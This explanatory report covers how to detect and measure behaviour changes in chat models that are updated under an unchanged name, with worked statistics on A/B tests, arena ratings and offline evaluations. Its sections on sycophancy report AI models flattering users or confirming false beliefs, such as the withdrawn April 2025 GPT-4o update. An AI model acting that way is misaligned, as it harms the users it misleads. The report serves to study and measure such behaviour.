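# Measuring behaviour changes in a chat model that is updated under the same name

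## Updates that keep the same model name, and the GPT-4o update of August 2024

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece using patterns learned from large amounts of existing text. The company behind an assistant keeps changing the model after launch, often without changing its public name or version number. This is an unversioned update. Users see the same name in the menu, but the answers may have become longer, warmer or more cautious. Measuring such a change means finding out whether the answers differ, how they differ, and whether they are better. Small differences reach many people because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

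On 12 August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The announcement, reproduced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), begins with "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version, based on experiment results and qualitative feedback, and that the update was not a new frontier-class model. OpenAI also said it would have liked to tell users exactly how the responses had changed, but that how to "granularly benchmark and communicate model behavior improvements" was still a research problem it was working on.

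OpenAI's statement that users "tend to prefer" the new version is a claim about an average. OpenAI published no win rate (the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people choose the new version's answer), no number of users and no description of the experiments. It gave user preference as its reason, but it also had other measurements. It wrote that its team was adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods based on "user feedback, offline evaluations, and more", and that this update came about in the same way. An offline evaluation is a test on a fixed set of prompts, run without live users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest GPT4o model is probably a bit better* attributed the missing detail to a lack of research methods, which is roughly right. OpenAI's staff presumably knew what data they had added and removed, but they lacked a reliable way to use that knowledge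 to describe the model's answers in detail.

On 12 August, ChatGPT's account on X told users that the new GPT-4o model had been out "since last week". VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o had seemed different and better to users before OpenAI confirmed an update, and that some of them had concluded it had a new step-by-step way of reasoning. OpenAI said there was no new reasoning process and that a user's particular prompt could produce that kind of answer. VentureBeat, which had put the theory in its headline, had to publish a correction. Other users thought the change was superficial or hardly noticeable.

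### Snapshots and aliases

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Pretraining first sets the weights using a large amount of text. Post-training then adjusts them to shape how the model answers, through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, usually identified by a date. An alias is a model name that the provider can switch to a newer snapshot at any time.

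OpenAI used both kinds of name in August 2024, and they are easy to confuse. On 6 August it released the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in its API, which lets outside developers send prompts from their own software. The unannounced ChatGPT update went live at about the same time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for developers lists the alias chatgpt-4o-latest under 15 August. This alias would point to whatever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was using. When a developer asked why there were two versions of GPT-4o, Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI's technical staff replied, in a post that VentureBeat reproduced, that chatgpt-4o-latest was "a chat-optimized model" and that the company had optimised gpt-4o-2024-08-06 for API work such as following instructions and function calling (letting the model trigger other software). A spokesperson said less specifically that the ChatGPT variant "may differ from what's in the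 API". These statements don't show how much training the two models shared, but they do show that a benchmark score for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 does not measure the update that ChatGPT users received.

Snapshots are useful for comparing an old version with a new one because they don't change. OpenAI tells developers in its API reference to expect the same prompt to work differently from one snapshot to the next, and it classes these differences as non-breaking changes, which don't need a new API version. With an alias, the behaviour can change overnight. For this reason, in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) called chatgpt-4o-latest "risky to build software against". Willison was writing about the March 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced in a single tweet, at first without an entry in the developers' changelog.

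OpenAI said then that it planned to bring the March improvements to a dated model within weeks. Well over a year later, it had still not done so, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. The newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o was still the one from 20 November 2024, and OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. Outsiders who want to test the GPT-4o of spring 2025 can no longer run it and must rely on answers that somebody saved at the time.

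OpenAI has handled other models differently. When it moved the alias of a small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, to a December 2025 snapshot, it named the new snapshot in the changelog and told developers which older one to request if they needed the previous behaviour. Developers can therefore run both versions on the same prompts and compare the outputs.

### What can change while the name stays the same

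The most obvious kind of update is a change to the model's weights. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, moving its training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The company reported better results in mathematics and science and more frequent use of emoji.

A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and quicker to adapt its tone. ("Instant" models answer at once, while "Thinking" models first work through a problem at length.) A few sentences in the system prompt can alter the tone of every answer. Someone who tests the same weights through the API, with a different system prompt or none, will miss the change.

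Routing is harder to see from outside. ChatGPT can pass a message to a model other than the one the user selected. Wu recounts that in late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation on sensitive or emotional topics. A person who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore be reading answers from GPT-5, and might well conclude that GPT-4o had changed. Routing rules also change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 14 September 2026 the company stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant to Thinking, but kept the option to switch for safety purposes.

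The last of these settings is thinking time, the amount of work a reasoning model does before it replies. ChatGPT offered several levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered two of them, Standard and Light, after observing that users preferred faster responses. The same update lowered a third level, Extended, by mistake. OpenAI lowered Standard again on 3 February, "based on testing", and restored Extended the next day. Users who chose Extended had therefore been getting less thinking time than before for 25 days. OpenAI described all of these changes in one entry dated 4 February, which also said that it periodically adjusts default thinking times through experiments meant to balance answer quality and speed. Anyone who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" in ChatGPT in December and again in late January was comparing two different products, even if the model's weights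 had not changed.

Faults in the surrounding software have the same effect. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had degraded their understanding of pictures, and advised developers whose products use images to rerun their evaluations. Other changes should leave the answers as they were. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged. A careful customer might still want to check the answers in the same way as for a new model.

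### The practice since 2024

OpenAI has continued to update models under the same name. The table lists the main cases and what the company announced each time. Entries up to May 2026 come from OpenAI's model log, and later ones come from its ChatGPT notes.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Users tend to prefer it |
| 3 Sep 2024 | GPT-4o | Makes better use of uploaded files and memory |
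| 20 Nov 2024 | GPT-4o | More natural writing, better work with files |
| 29 Jan 2025 | GPT-4o | Newer knowledge, stronger in science and images, more emoji |
| 27 Mar 2025 | GPT-4o | Follows instructions better, more concise, fewer emoji |
| 25 Apr 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive, guides conversations better |
| 3 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Recognises and supports people in distress better |
| 10 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, important information first |
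| 16 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone, fewer teaser phrases |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Grasps the goal behind a question, less templated formatting |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers |
| 16 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better with tools, several agents in parallel |

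The descriptions have become more specific since August 2024. Some name things that a program could count, such as emoji, bullet points, or teasers like "You'll never believe…". Others are close to a matter of taste. *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI's post on X about the June 2026 update described the model as "more fun to talk to". The fuller note promised responses that should feel "more tasteful and cohesive". None of the announcements in the table gives scores for both the old and new versions. The January 2025 entry comes closest, as it names the academic tests on which GPT-4o had improved but doesn't give the results.

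OpenAI does publish a figure where the task has a right answer, as in transcription, where the output can be checked against the spoken words. Two days after the June 2026 update, it replaced the model that turns dictated speech into text and reported a word error rate at least 10 per cent lower for the top languages it had tested. Nobody has an equivalent measure for tact. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", much the same difficulty it had described in August 2024.

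OpenAI has also kept separate variants for chat and for developers. The update of 6 August 2026 changed GPT-5.6 Sol only in ordinary chats, and did not change the models in OpenAI's agent products, Work and Codex. In November OpenAI gave developers a model named GPT-6.2 Sol, and a week later ChatGPT's Chat tab received a version of it tuned for chat, according to *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026). The current alias for the chat variant, chat-latest, has no version number. OpenAI moved it to new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and the changelog entries for those dates do not themselves describe how the answers changed.

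### Did it change, what changed, and is it better?

The August 2024 note said whether the update was an improvement but said little about what had changed. It is coherent to answer the first question without fully answering the second, because they require different measurements.

To tell whether a model has changed, a tester needs two sets of answers and a rough idea of how much two sets from the same model differ. The tester doesn't have to define what makes an answer good. Whether the model has changed is the question that matters most to a developer whose product has stopped working properly, and to outsiders who suspect an unannounced change.

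To learn what changed, the tester has to describe the difference as changes in particular behaviours, such as how long answers are, how often they use lists, or how readily the model refuses requests or flatters the user. Each behaviour needs a definition and a scoring method. The developer's intention is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of its responses, and withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

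Whether the new version is better depends on the standard chosen. It might be which answers users prefer, what a doctor or lawyer thinks of an answer, or how well an answer follows a written policy. OpenAI has a written policy for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which it also revises. In October 2025 it added guidance on signs of delusion and mania and on users' emotional reliance on the assistant. An answer that met the standard one year may therefore fall short the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

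The answers to these questions can differ. If an update makes replies much shorter, and half of users like this while the other half dislike it equally, a preference test will show a tie even though the behaviour has changed a great deal. Users may also prefer a version for qualities that don't benefit them. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew four days later because it was too agreeable.

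### Behaviour, capability and chance

A capability is something a model can do when asked in a suitable way, such as solving a differential equation. A behaviour is what it tends to do with a given kind of prompt, such as opening with a compliment or ending with an offer of more help. A model that fills its answers with bullet points can usually write paragraphs too, so a capability test may not detect a change in that habit. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because a model that has picked up a habit of answering briefly, or that has less time to think, may do worse on hard problems it could otherwise solve.

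A chat model's habits are tendencies, and chance makes them hard to measure. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so a screenshot from before an update and another from after it are very weak evidence that the model changed.

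More answers give better evidence, and a tester can use elementary statistics to calculate how much better. Suppose a lab wants to know whether an update has made a model use bulleted lists more often. It collects 200 answers from the old version and 200 from the new, each to a separately drawn prompt, and finds lists in 60 of the old answers (30 per cent) and 72 of the new (36 per cent).

The standard error is how far a measured figure would typically be from the true one if the lab repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts and answers. For a share p measured on n answers, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is 3.2 percentage points for the old version and 3.4 for the new. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.7 points.

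A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the interval for the measured rise of 6 points is roughly −3 to +15 points. The lab can't rule out either no change or a large increase.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size when the difference is real. If the true rise is 6 points, 200 answers per version give a power of only about 25 per cent, so about three times out of four the lab would report no significant change even though the rise was real. To reach the usual target of 80 per cent, it would need about 960 answers per version, and roughly four times that number to detect a rise half as large.

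By contrast, a company with a billion users can collect enough answers to detect changes that may be too small to matter. With a million answers from each version, a rise from 30.0 to 30.2 per cent in the share containing a list is about three standard errors from zero, so the lab can be confident that it is real. A larger sample can't show whether two extra lists per thousand answers matter to anybody.

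## Preference tests: asking users which version they like better

In August 2024 OpenAI said users tended to prefer the updated GPT-4o, citing experiment results and qualitative feedback, but gave no details of the experiments. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the company's usual procedure. Once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it randomly assigns a small number of users to the new version and leaves others on the old one. To compare the versions, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

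The simpler method of comparing users' ratings from the month before an update with those from the month after is unreliable, because users' standards can change in between. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then pick the better answer, declare a tie or call both bad. All the model versions were fixed, yet the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, against an average of 17.1 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, and the trend remained when the study allowed for changes in the prompts. Visitors had seen better models in the meantime and probably expected more.

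At that rate, this kind of dissatisfaction would rise by ten points in six months even if the company left its model alone. In an A/B test, both groups judge during the same weeks and with the same expectations, so the drift affects both and doesn't change the difference between them.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

ChatGPT puts two small buttons under its answers, and OpenAI counts how often users of each version press them. The counts include only users who choose to press a button, and few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, followed 372 users through about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6 per cent.

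Users who rate answers are unlikely to be typical of all users. Suppose that a share s of answers satisfies the user, that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up with probability u, and that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down with probability d. The share of thumbs-up among all ratings is su / (su + (1 − s)d). If 80 per cent of answers satisfy the user, and if u is 1 per cent and d is 4 per cent, only half of the ratings will be positive.

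Random assignment removes this distortion from the comparison as long as both versions prompt clicks at the same rates, but an update can change those rates. Suppose the new version satisfies exactly as many users as the old one, but its warmer manner leads satisfied users to press thumbs-up 1.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The positive share of ratings would rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

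*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that needs only rough estimates of how often thumbs-up arrive and how much more often thumbs-down do. In tests on a public dataset with simulated selective feedback, the corrected estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality. That is accurate enough to detect a broken product, but most unversioned updates produce much smaller differences.

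### Side-by-side choices

Sometimes ChatGPT shows a user two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The company records the choices and works out the new version's win rate. This is a cleaner measurement than thumbs ratings because the same person judges both versions on the same prompt. It also seems more stable over time. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

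The sample consists of users who get the request and don't skip it. Some of them will favour whichever answer appears on the left, so the company has to randomise the positions. A harder problem is that people can only judge what they can see. They notice length, layout and tone immediately, but a user who asks about a point of law often can't tell whether the cited case exists. The choice also concerns a single reply, so the test can't show whether an opening compliment that users like at first will be tiresome by the fiftieth conversation.

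Companies can partly avoid this problem by paying experts to compare the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that expert evaluators preferred the answers of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to those of its predecessor o1-mini 56 per cent of the time, and cited fewer critical errors on difficult questions. Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary users miss, but they may not write the same kinds of prompts or have the same tastes.

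### Usage patterns

OpenAI doesn't list the usage patterns it examines. Obvious candidates are whether people come back the next day, how many messages they send and how often they ask for a new answer. Everybody in the test contributes to these figures without having to rate anything, so they avoid the self-selection in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The figures are hard to interpret, though. A long conversation may mean that the user was absorbed, or that the model needed several attempts. *Reading Between the Lines* tried to infer satisfaction from users' next messages, and noted that users often have to explain what was wrong to get a better answer but have no such need to comment on a good one. A user who says nothing may therefore be satisfied or may have given up.

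Usage also reflects convenience. OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, but that preference was not evidence that the faster responses were as accurate. A test lasting a few days also can't measure whether people will still be using the product in six months, or whether they will be glad they used it.

### How many comparisons a lab needs

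A win rate is a proportion, so its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons and a win rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 52 per cent is very weak evidence that users prefer one version.

The number of comparisons a lab needs depends on the error rates it will accept. To keep the chance of a false alarm at the usual 5 per cent, the lab reports a difference only if the measured win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the true win rate must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, because a normally distributed measurement falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80 per cent of the time. The true win rate must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors from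 50 per cent. If it is 52 per cent, then 0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons, and the lab needs about 4,900.

Thumbs ratings are far less efficient because they come from two separate groups of users, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a rise from about 50 to 52 per cent takes roughly 9,800 ratings in each group. If ChatGPT users rated as rarely as the Cider Chat users did, collecting that many would take 1.6 million turns per group.

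The figure of 4,900 is also correct only if the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if the same people vote many times. If each user makes m comparisons and the correlation between two choices by the same user is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten comparisons per user and a modest correlation of 0.1, 4,900 would rise to about 9,300. The effect can be larger in real data. On Chatbot Arena, the most active 1 per cent of voters cast 22 per cent of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Events that affected all the votes in a week mattered even more, and allowing for them raised the standard error of their main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18 points.

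For the interval around a win rate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a formula known as the Wilson score interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent.

Wilson's interval matters most for small samples and lopsided results. If a new version wins 19 of 20 comparisons, the simple rule of two standard errors either side gives an interval that runs past 100 per cent, while Wilson's runs from 76 to 99. For OpenAI's 56 per cent, the two methods would give nearly the same interval, but its width would depend heavily on the number of comparisons, which OpenAI's note doesn't include. With 100 comparisons, the interval would run from 46 to 65 per cent, so users might actually have preferred o1-mini. With 1,000, it would run from 53 to 59.

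### Turning win rates into ratings

A win rate compares two models. To place many models on one scale, statisticians use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single number for its strength and assumes that the probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two numbers. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

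where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate p: 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). For 52 per cent this is 400 × log₁₀(52/48), or about 14 points.

| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Comparisons needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |

To fit the model, a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two versions can then be compared even if users never saw them side by side. If the old version beats some third model 60 per cent of the time (a rating gap of 70 points) and the new version beats it 62 per cent of the time (85 points), the formula predicts that the new version would beat the old one about 52 per cent of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe how good each version is. If the new version is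 better at code and worse at conversation, the result will depend on what people ask.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions. Two models that score 1300 in different years' tables may therefore not be equally good.

### Strangers voting on anonymous answers

On Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS launched in May 2023, visitors enter prompts of their choice and vote between two models that the site selects. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. A vote doesn't count if one of the models reveals its identity during the conversation, according to the rules reproduced in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). For an outsider, this is the closest equivalent to the side-by-side test inside ChatGPT, but the voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots.

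The arena ran into the problem of unversioned updates early on. Its first rating system updated scores after every vote and gave recent votes more weight, which suits a chess player who improves. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley–Terry, which treats each model as fixed. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the switch forced LMSYS to separate two snapshots of GPT-4 that it had been counting as one model. The March snapshot scored 1201 and the June snapshot 1152. The 49-point gap means voters would choose the older version about 57 per cent of the time.

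OpenAI's API had switched from one snapshot to the other on 27 June, so the two had mostly faced different voters and opponents. LMSYS cautioned that either difference could have produced the gap, and put the March snapshot back on the site to face the June one directly. After about 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well.

The August 2024 update appeared on the arena before OpenAI had confirmed it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that a model called "anonymous-chatbot" collected over 11,000 votes in a week, and that the arena identified it on 14 August as the new ChatGPT model. Its score of 1314 put it first, 17 points ahead of an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In coding, it scored more than 30 points above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

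Tom's Guide gave no interval, but we can estimate one from other models. In an April 2025 copy of the arena's table on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, models with about 11,600 votes have 95 per cent intervals of roughly 6 points either way. If the same held in August 2024, a lead of 17 points was very unlikely to be luck. The lead was also small, as 17 points corresponds to a win rate of 52.4 per cent under the formula. The 30-point gain in coding corresponds to about 54 per cent.

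The April 2025 table also shows how much GPT-4o had changed under one name. The original snapshot of May 2024 had 1285 points, the ChatGPT version of January 2025 had 1375 and the version of March 2025 had 1406. At those ratings, the March version would beat the original in two out of three comparisons. The snapshot that OpenAI had optimised for developers, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had 1265 points, fewer than the model it succeeded, but visitors who came for a pleasant chat had no reason to notice improvements in function calling.

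Critics attacked the arena's practices in 2025 because companies could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score, and because large companies received more of the voting data than developers of open models did. The arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that testing variants before release helps a company find the one people prefer. This reply addresses the complaint about access better than it addresses the bias from publishing only the best score. If a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 4.6 points above the true rating by chance. Scoring the chosen variant on fresh votes would remove this bias.

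In another case, in April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the arena that it had tuned to human preference and that differed from the model the public received. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and announced a change to its own policy.

### Length, layout and tone

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, so two weeks after the August result the arena published a way to separate out these effects, called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. A difference of 20 tokens (the small chunks of text that models work with) therefore counts for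 much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The method estimates the weight of each feature together with the ratings.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling puts length in units of one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 per cent of the time against one from an equally strong model. That advantage is larger than the August 2024 update's lead over Gemini.

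Some models fell sharply when LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length and formatting. GPT-4o mini dropped from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. The updated ChatGPT model stayed first, so its length and formatting don't fully account for its position. But the May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from fifth place to second. The ranks alone don't show whether part of the update's advantage over the May version was stylistic, or whether the May version only overtook models that lost more from the adjustment.

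The organisation, now called Arena, later extended the method to emoji and tone. *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for tone.

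All these estimates are observational. Writing out each step of a calculation makes an answer longer and often better, so the method attributes to length some of the effect of the reasoning. It is also debatable whether style should be subtracted at all, because if users find a well-organised answer more useful, its organisation is part of the improvement. For a lab trying to describe an update, the style weights may be more useful than the adjusted ranking, because they show which visible features were associated with winning.

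### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

An agreeable tone can become sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI later withdrew it for sycophancy and said afterwards that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Data from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to find conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution or wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.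 But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

This correlation comes from self-selected raters, and people who come for validation may simply give a thumbs-up more readily. The study offers better evidence that users can like an answer without benefiting from it. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". If they had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, that rating would still have counted in the model's favour. Asking users again later wouldn't always help, because most of those who had acted on a false belief continued to believe it.

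A randomised experiment produced different results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of it to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. For the rest, they had no chat. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the instruction raised this gap to 59 points.

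After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that their choice might be acted on. They found the more sycophantic version less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05). They were also less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may offer about as much validation as users want.

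The two results are compatible. Someone deciding how to invest three dollars wants to get it right, while someone asking whether an ex-partner was a narcissist may mainly want agreement. The experiment also took people about an hour, so it can't show how they would feel about a flattering assistant after months of use. A lab can't assume that a preference test will reward sycophancy or that it will punish it, so it needs to measure sycophancy separately.

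### What an average hides

Suppose an update makes a model more confident and direct. Users like this on 95 per cent of prompts, where the new version wins 54 per cent of comparisons. The other 5 per cent are questions about symptoms and medicines, where the confidence alarms people and the new version wins only 30 per cent. The overall win rate is 0.95 × 54 + 0.05 × 30 = 52.8 per cent. With 4,900 comparisons, that is almost four standard errors above 50, and the lab could truthfully announce that users tend to prefer the update.

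The same 4,900 comparisons include about 245 medical ones. A 30 per cent win rate on that many comparisons is unmistakably bad, so the lab would see the problem if it thought to look at medical prompts separately. If the affected group were ten times smaller, it would contribute only about 25 comparisons, and the 95 per cent interval around a 30 per cent win rate would run from about 16 to 50 per cent.

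A win rate of 52.8 per cent shows that people noticed something in the new answers and, on balance, liked it. They may have liked the directness, the shorter paragraphs or a friendlier first sentence, but the win rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

A win rate of 50 per cent is even less informative. A model compared with itself will score about 50 per cent. So will an update that wins 70 per cent of comparisons on programming and 30 per cent on personal advice, if users ask about both equally often. An update that invents twice as many references may also score 50 per cent if nobody looks them up. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a thousand ties give the same win rate as a thousand strong preferences split evenly. Reporting ties separately would help a lab distinguish indifference from disagreement, but it wouldn't reveal the invented references, because users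 who can't see a difference will call it a tie.

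## Offline evaluations: running both versions on the same prompts

A preference test misses invented references that users don't look up, but a lab can find them before launch with an offline evaluation. The lab gives the old and new versions the same prompts and grades the answers itself for a behaviour it chose in advance, such as inventing references.

### From a behaviour to a number

Suppose a lab suspects that an update has made its model more sycophantic. "Sycophantic" is too vague to score, so the lab picks one form of sycophancy, endorsing a seriously flawed plan without mentioning the flaw. It writes 1,000 prompts in which users describe such plans, such as a bakery budget that leaves out the rent. Because the writers planted the flaws, graders know what a good answer should mention.

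*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automates some of this work. The tool takes a researcher's description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios to test for it, and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Its scores correlated strongly with the researchers' labels.

The choice of prompts determines what the measured rate means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a new default chat model, uses prompts based on cases that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. Difficult prompts are still useful for comparing versions, because measuring rare behaviours takes many answers. If an update raises the rate of a failure from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, a lab needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80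 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

The lab then collects answers from both versions, preferably at the same time and with the same settings. Reusing the old version's launch scores is risky if that version has changed since. In its card, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of its predecessors and notes that their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch.

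The last step is to grade the answers. A simple program can count bullet points or check whether a cited court case is in a database. It gives the same result every time, but few behaviours are that easy to define. People can recognise a half-hearted warning about the rent, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Labs therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each answer and labels or scores it according to written instructions. To count factual errors, for example, OpenAI used a grading model with access to the web.

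### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

Suppose each version answers each of the 1,000 prompts once, and the old version endorses the flawed plan on 100 of them and the new version on 120.

| | New version endorses | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version endorses | 60 | 40 |
| Old version doesn't | 60 | 840 |

The behaviour has become more common by 2 percentage points. If the lab treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

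√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/1000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1000) = 1.4 points,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts. The rise is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

But the lab used the same prompts for both versions, so it can calculate a difference for each prompt. This is +1 for the 60 prompts that gained the behaviour, −1 for the 40 that lost it and 0 for the other 900. With b for the number of gains and c for the number of losses, the standard error of the average difference is

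√(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n) = √((0.100 − 0.0004)/1000) = 1.0 points.

With the answers paired by prompt, the same rise is about 2.0 standard errors, compared with 1.4 when the samples are treated as separate. Some prompts are much more likely than others to draw an endorsement from either version, and pairing removes this variation, which an analysis of separate samples counts as noise. To reach the same precision with separate samples, the lab would need almost twice as many prompts. Pairing helps only if the versions tend to behave alike on the same prompt. If their answers were unrelated, the behaviour would appear on about 108 prompts and disappear on 88, and the paired analysis would also give 1.4 standard errors.

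McNemar's test, a test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the prompts that changed. If the update had no effect, each of those 100 prompts would be as likely to gain the behaviour as to lose it, so getting 60 gains is like getting 60 heads in 100 fair coin tosses. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 5.7 per cent, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so a careful lab would run more prompts before drawing a conclusion.

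OpenAI used the exact version of this test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight kinds of disallowed content. The share of acceptable answers fell significantly for two of them, from 86.7 to 70.3 per cent for gore and from 85.7 to 80.6 per cent for sexual content.

### Several answers per prompt

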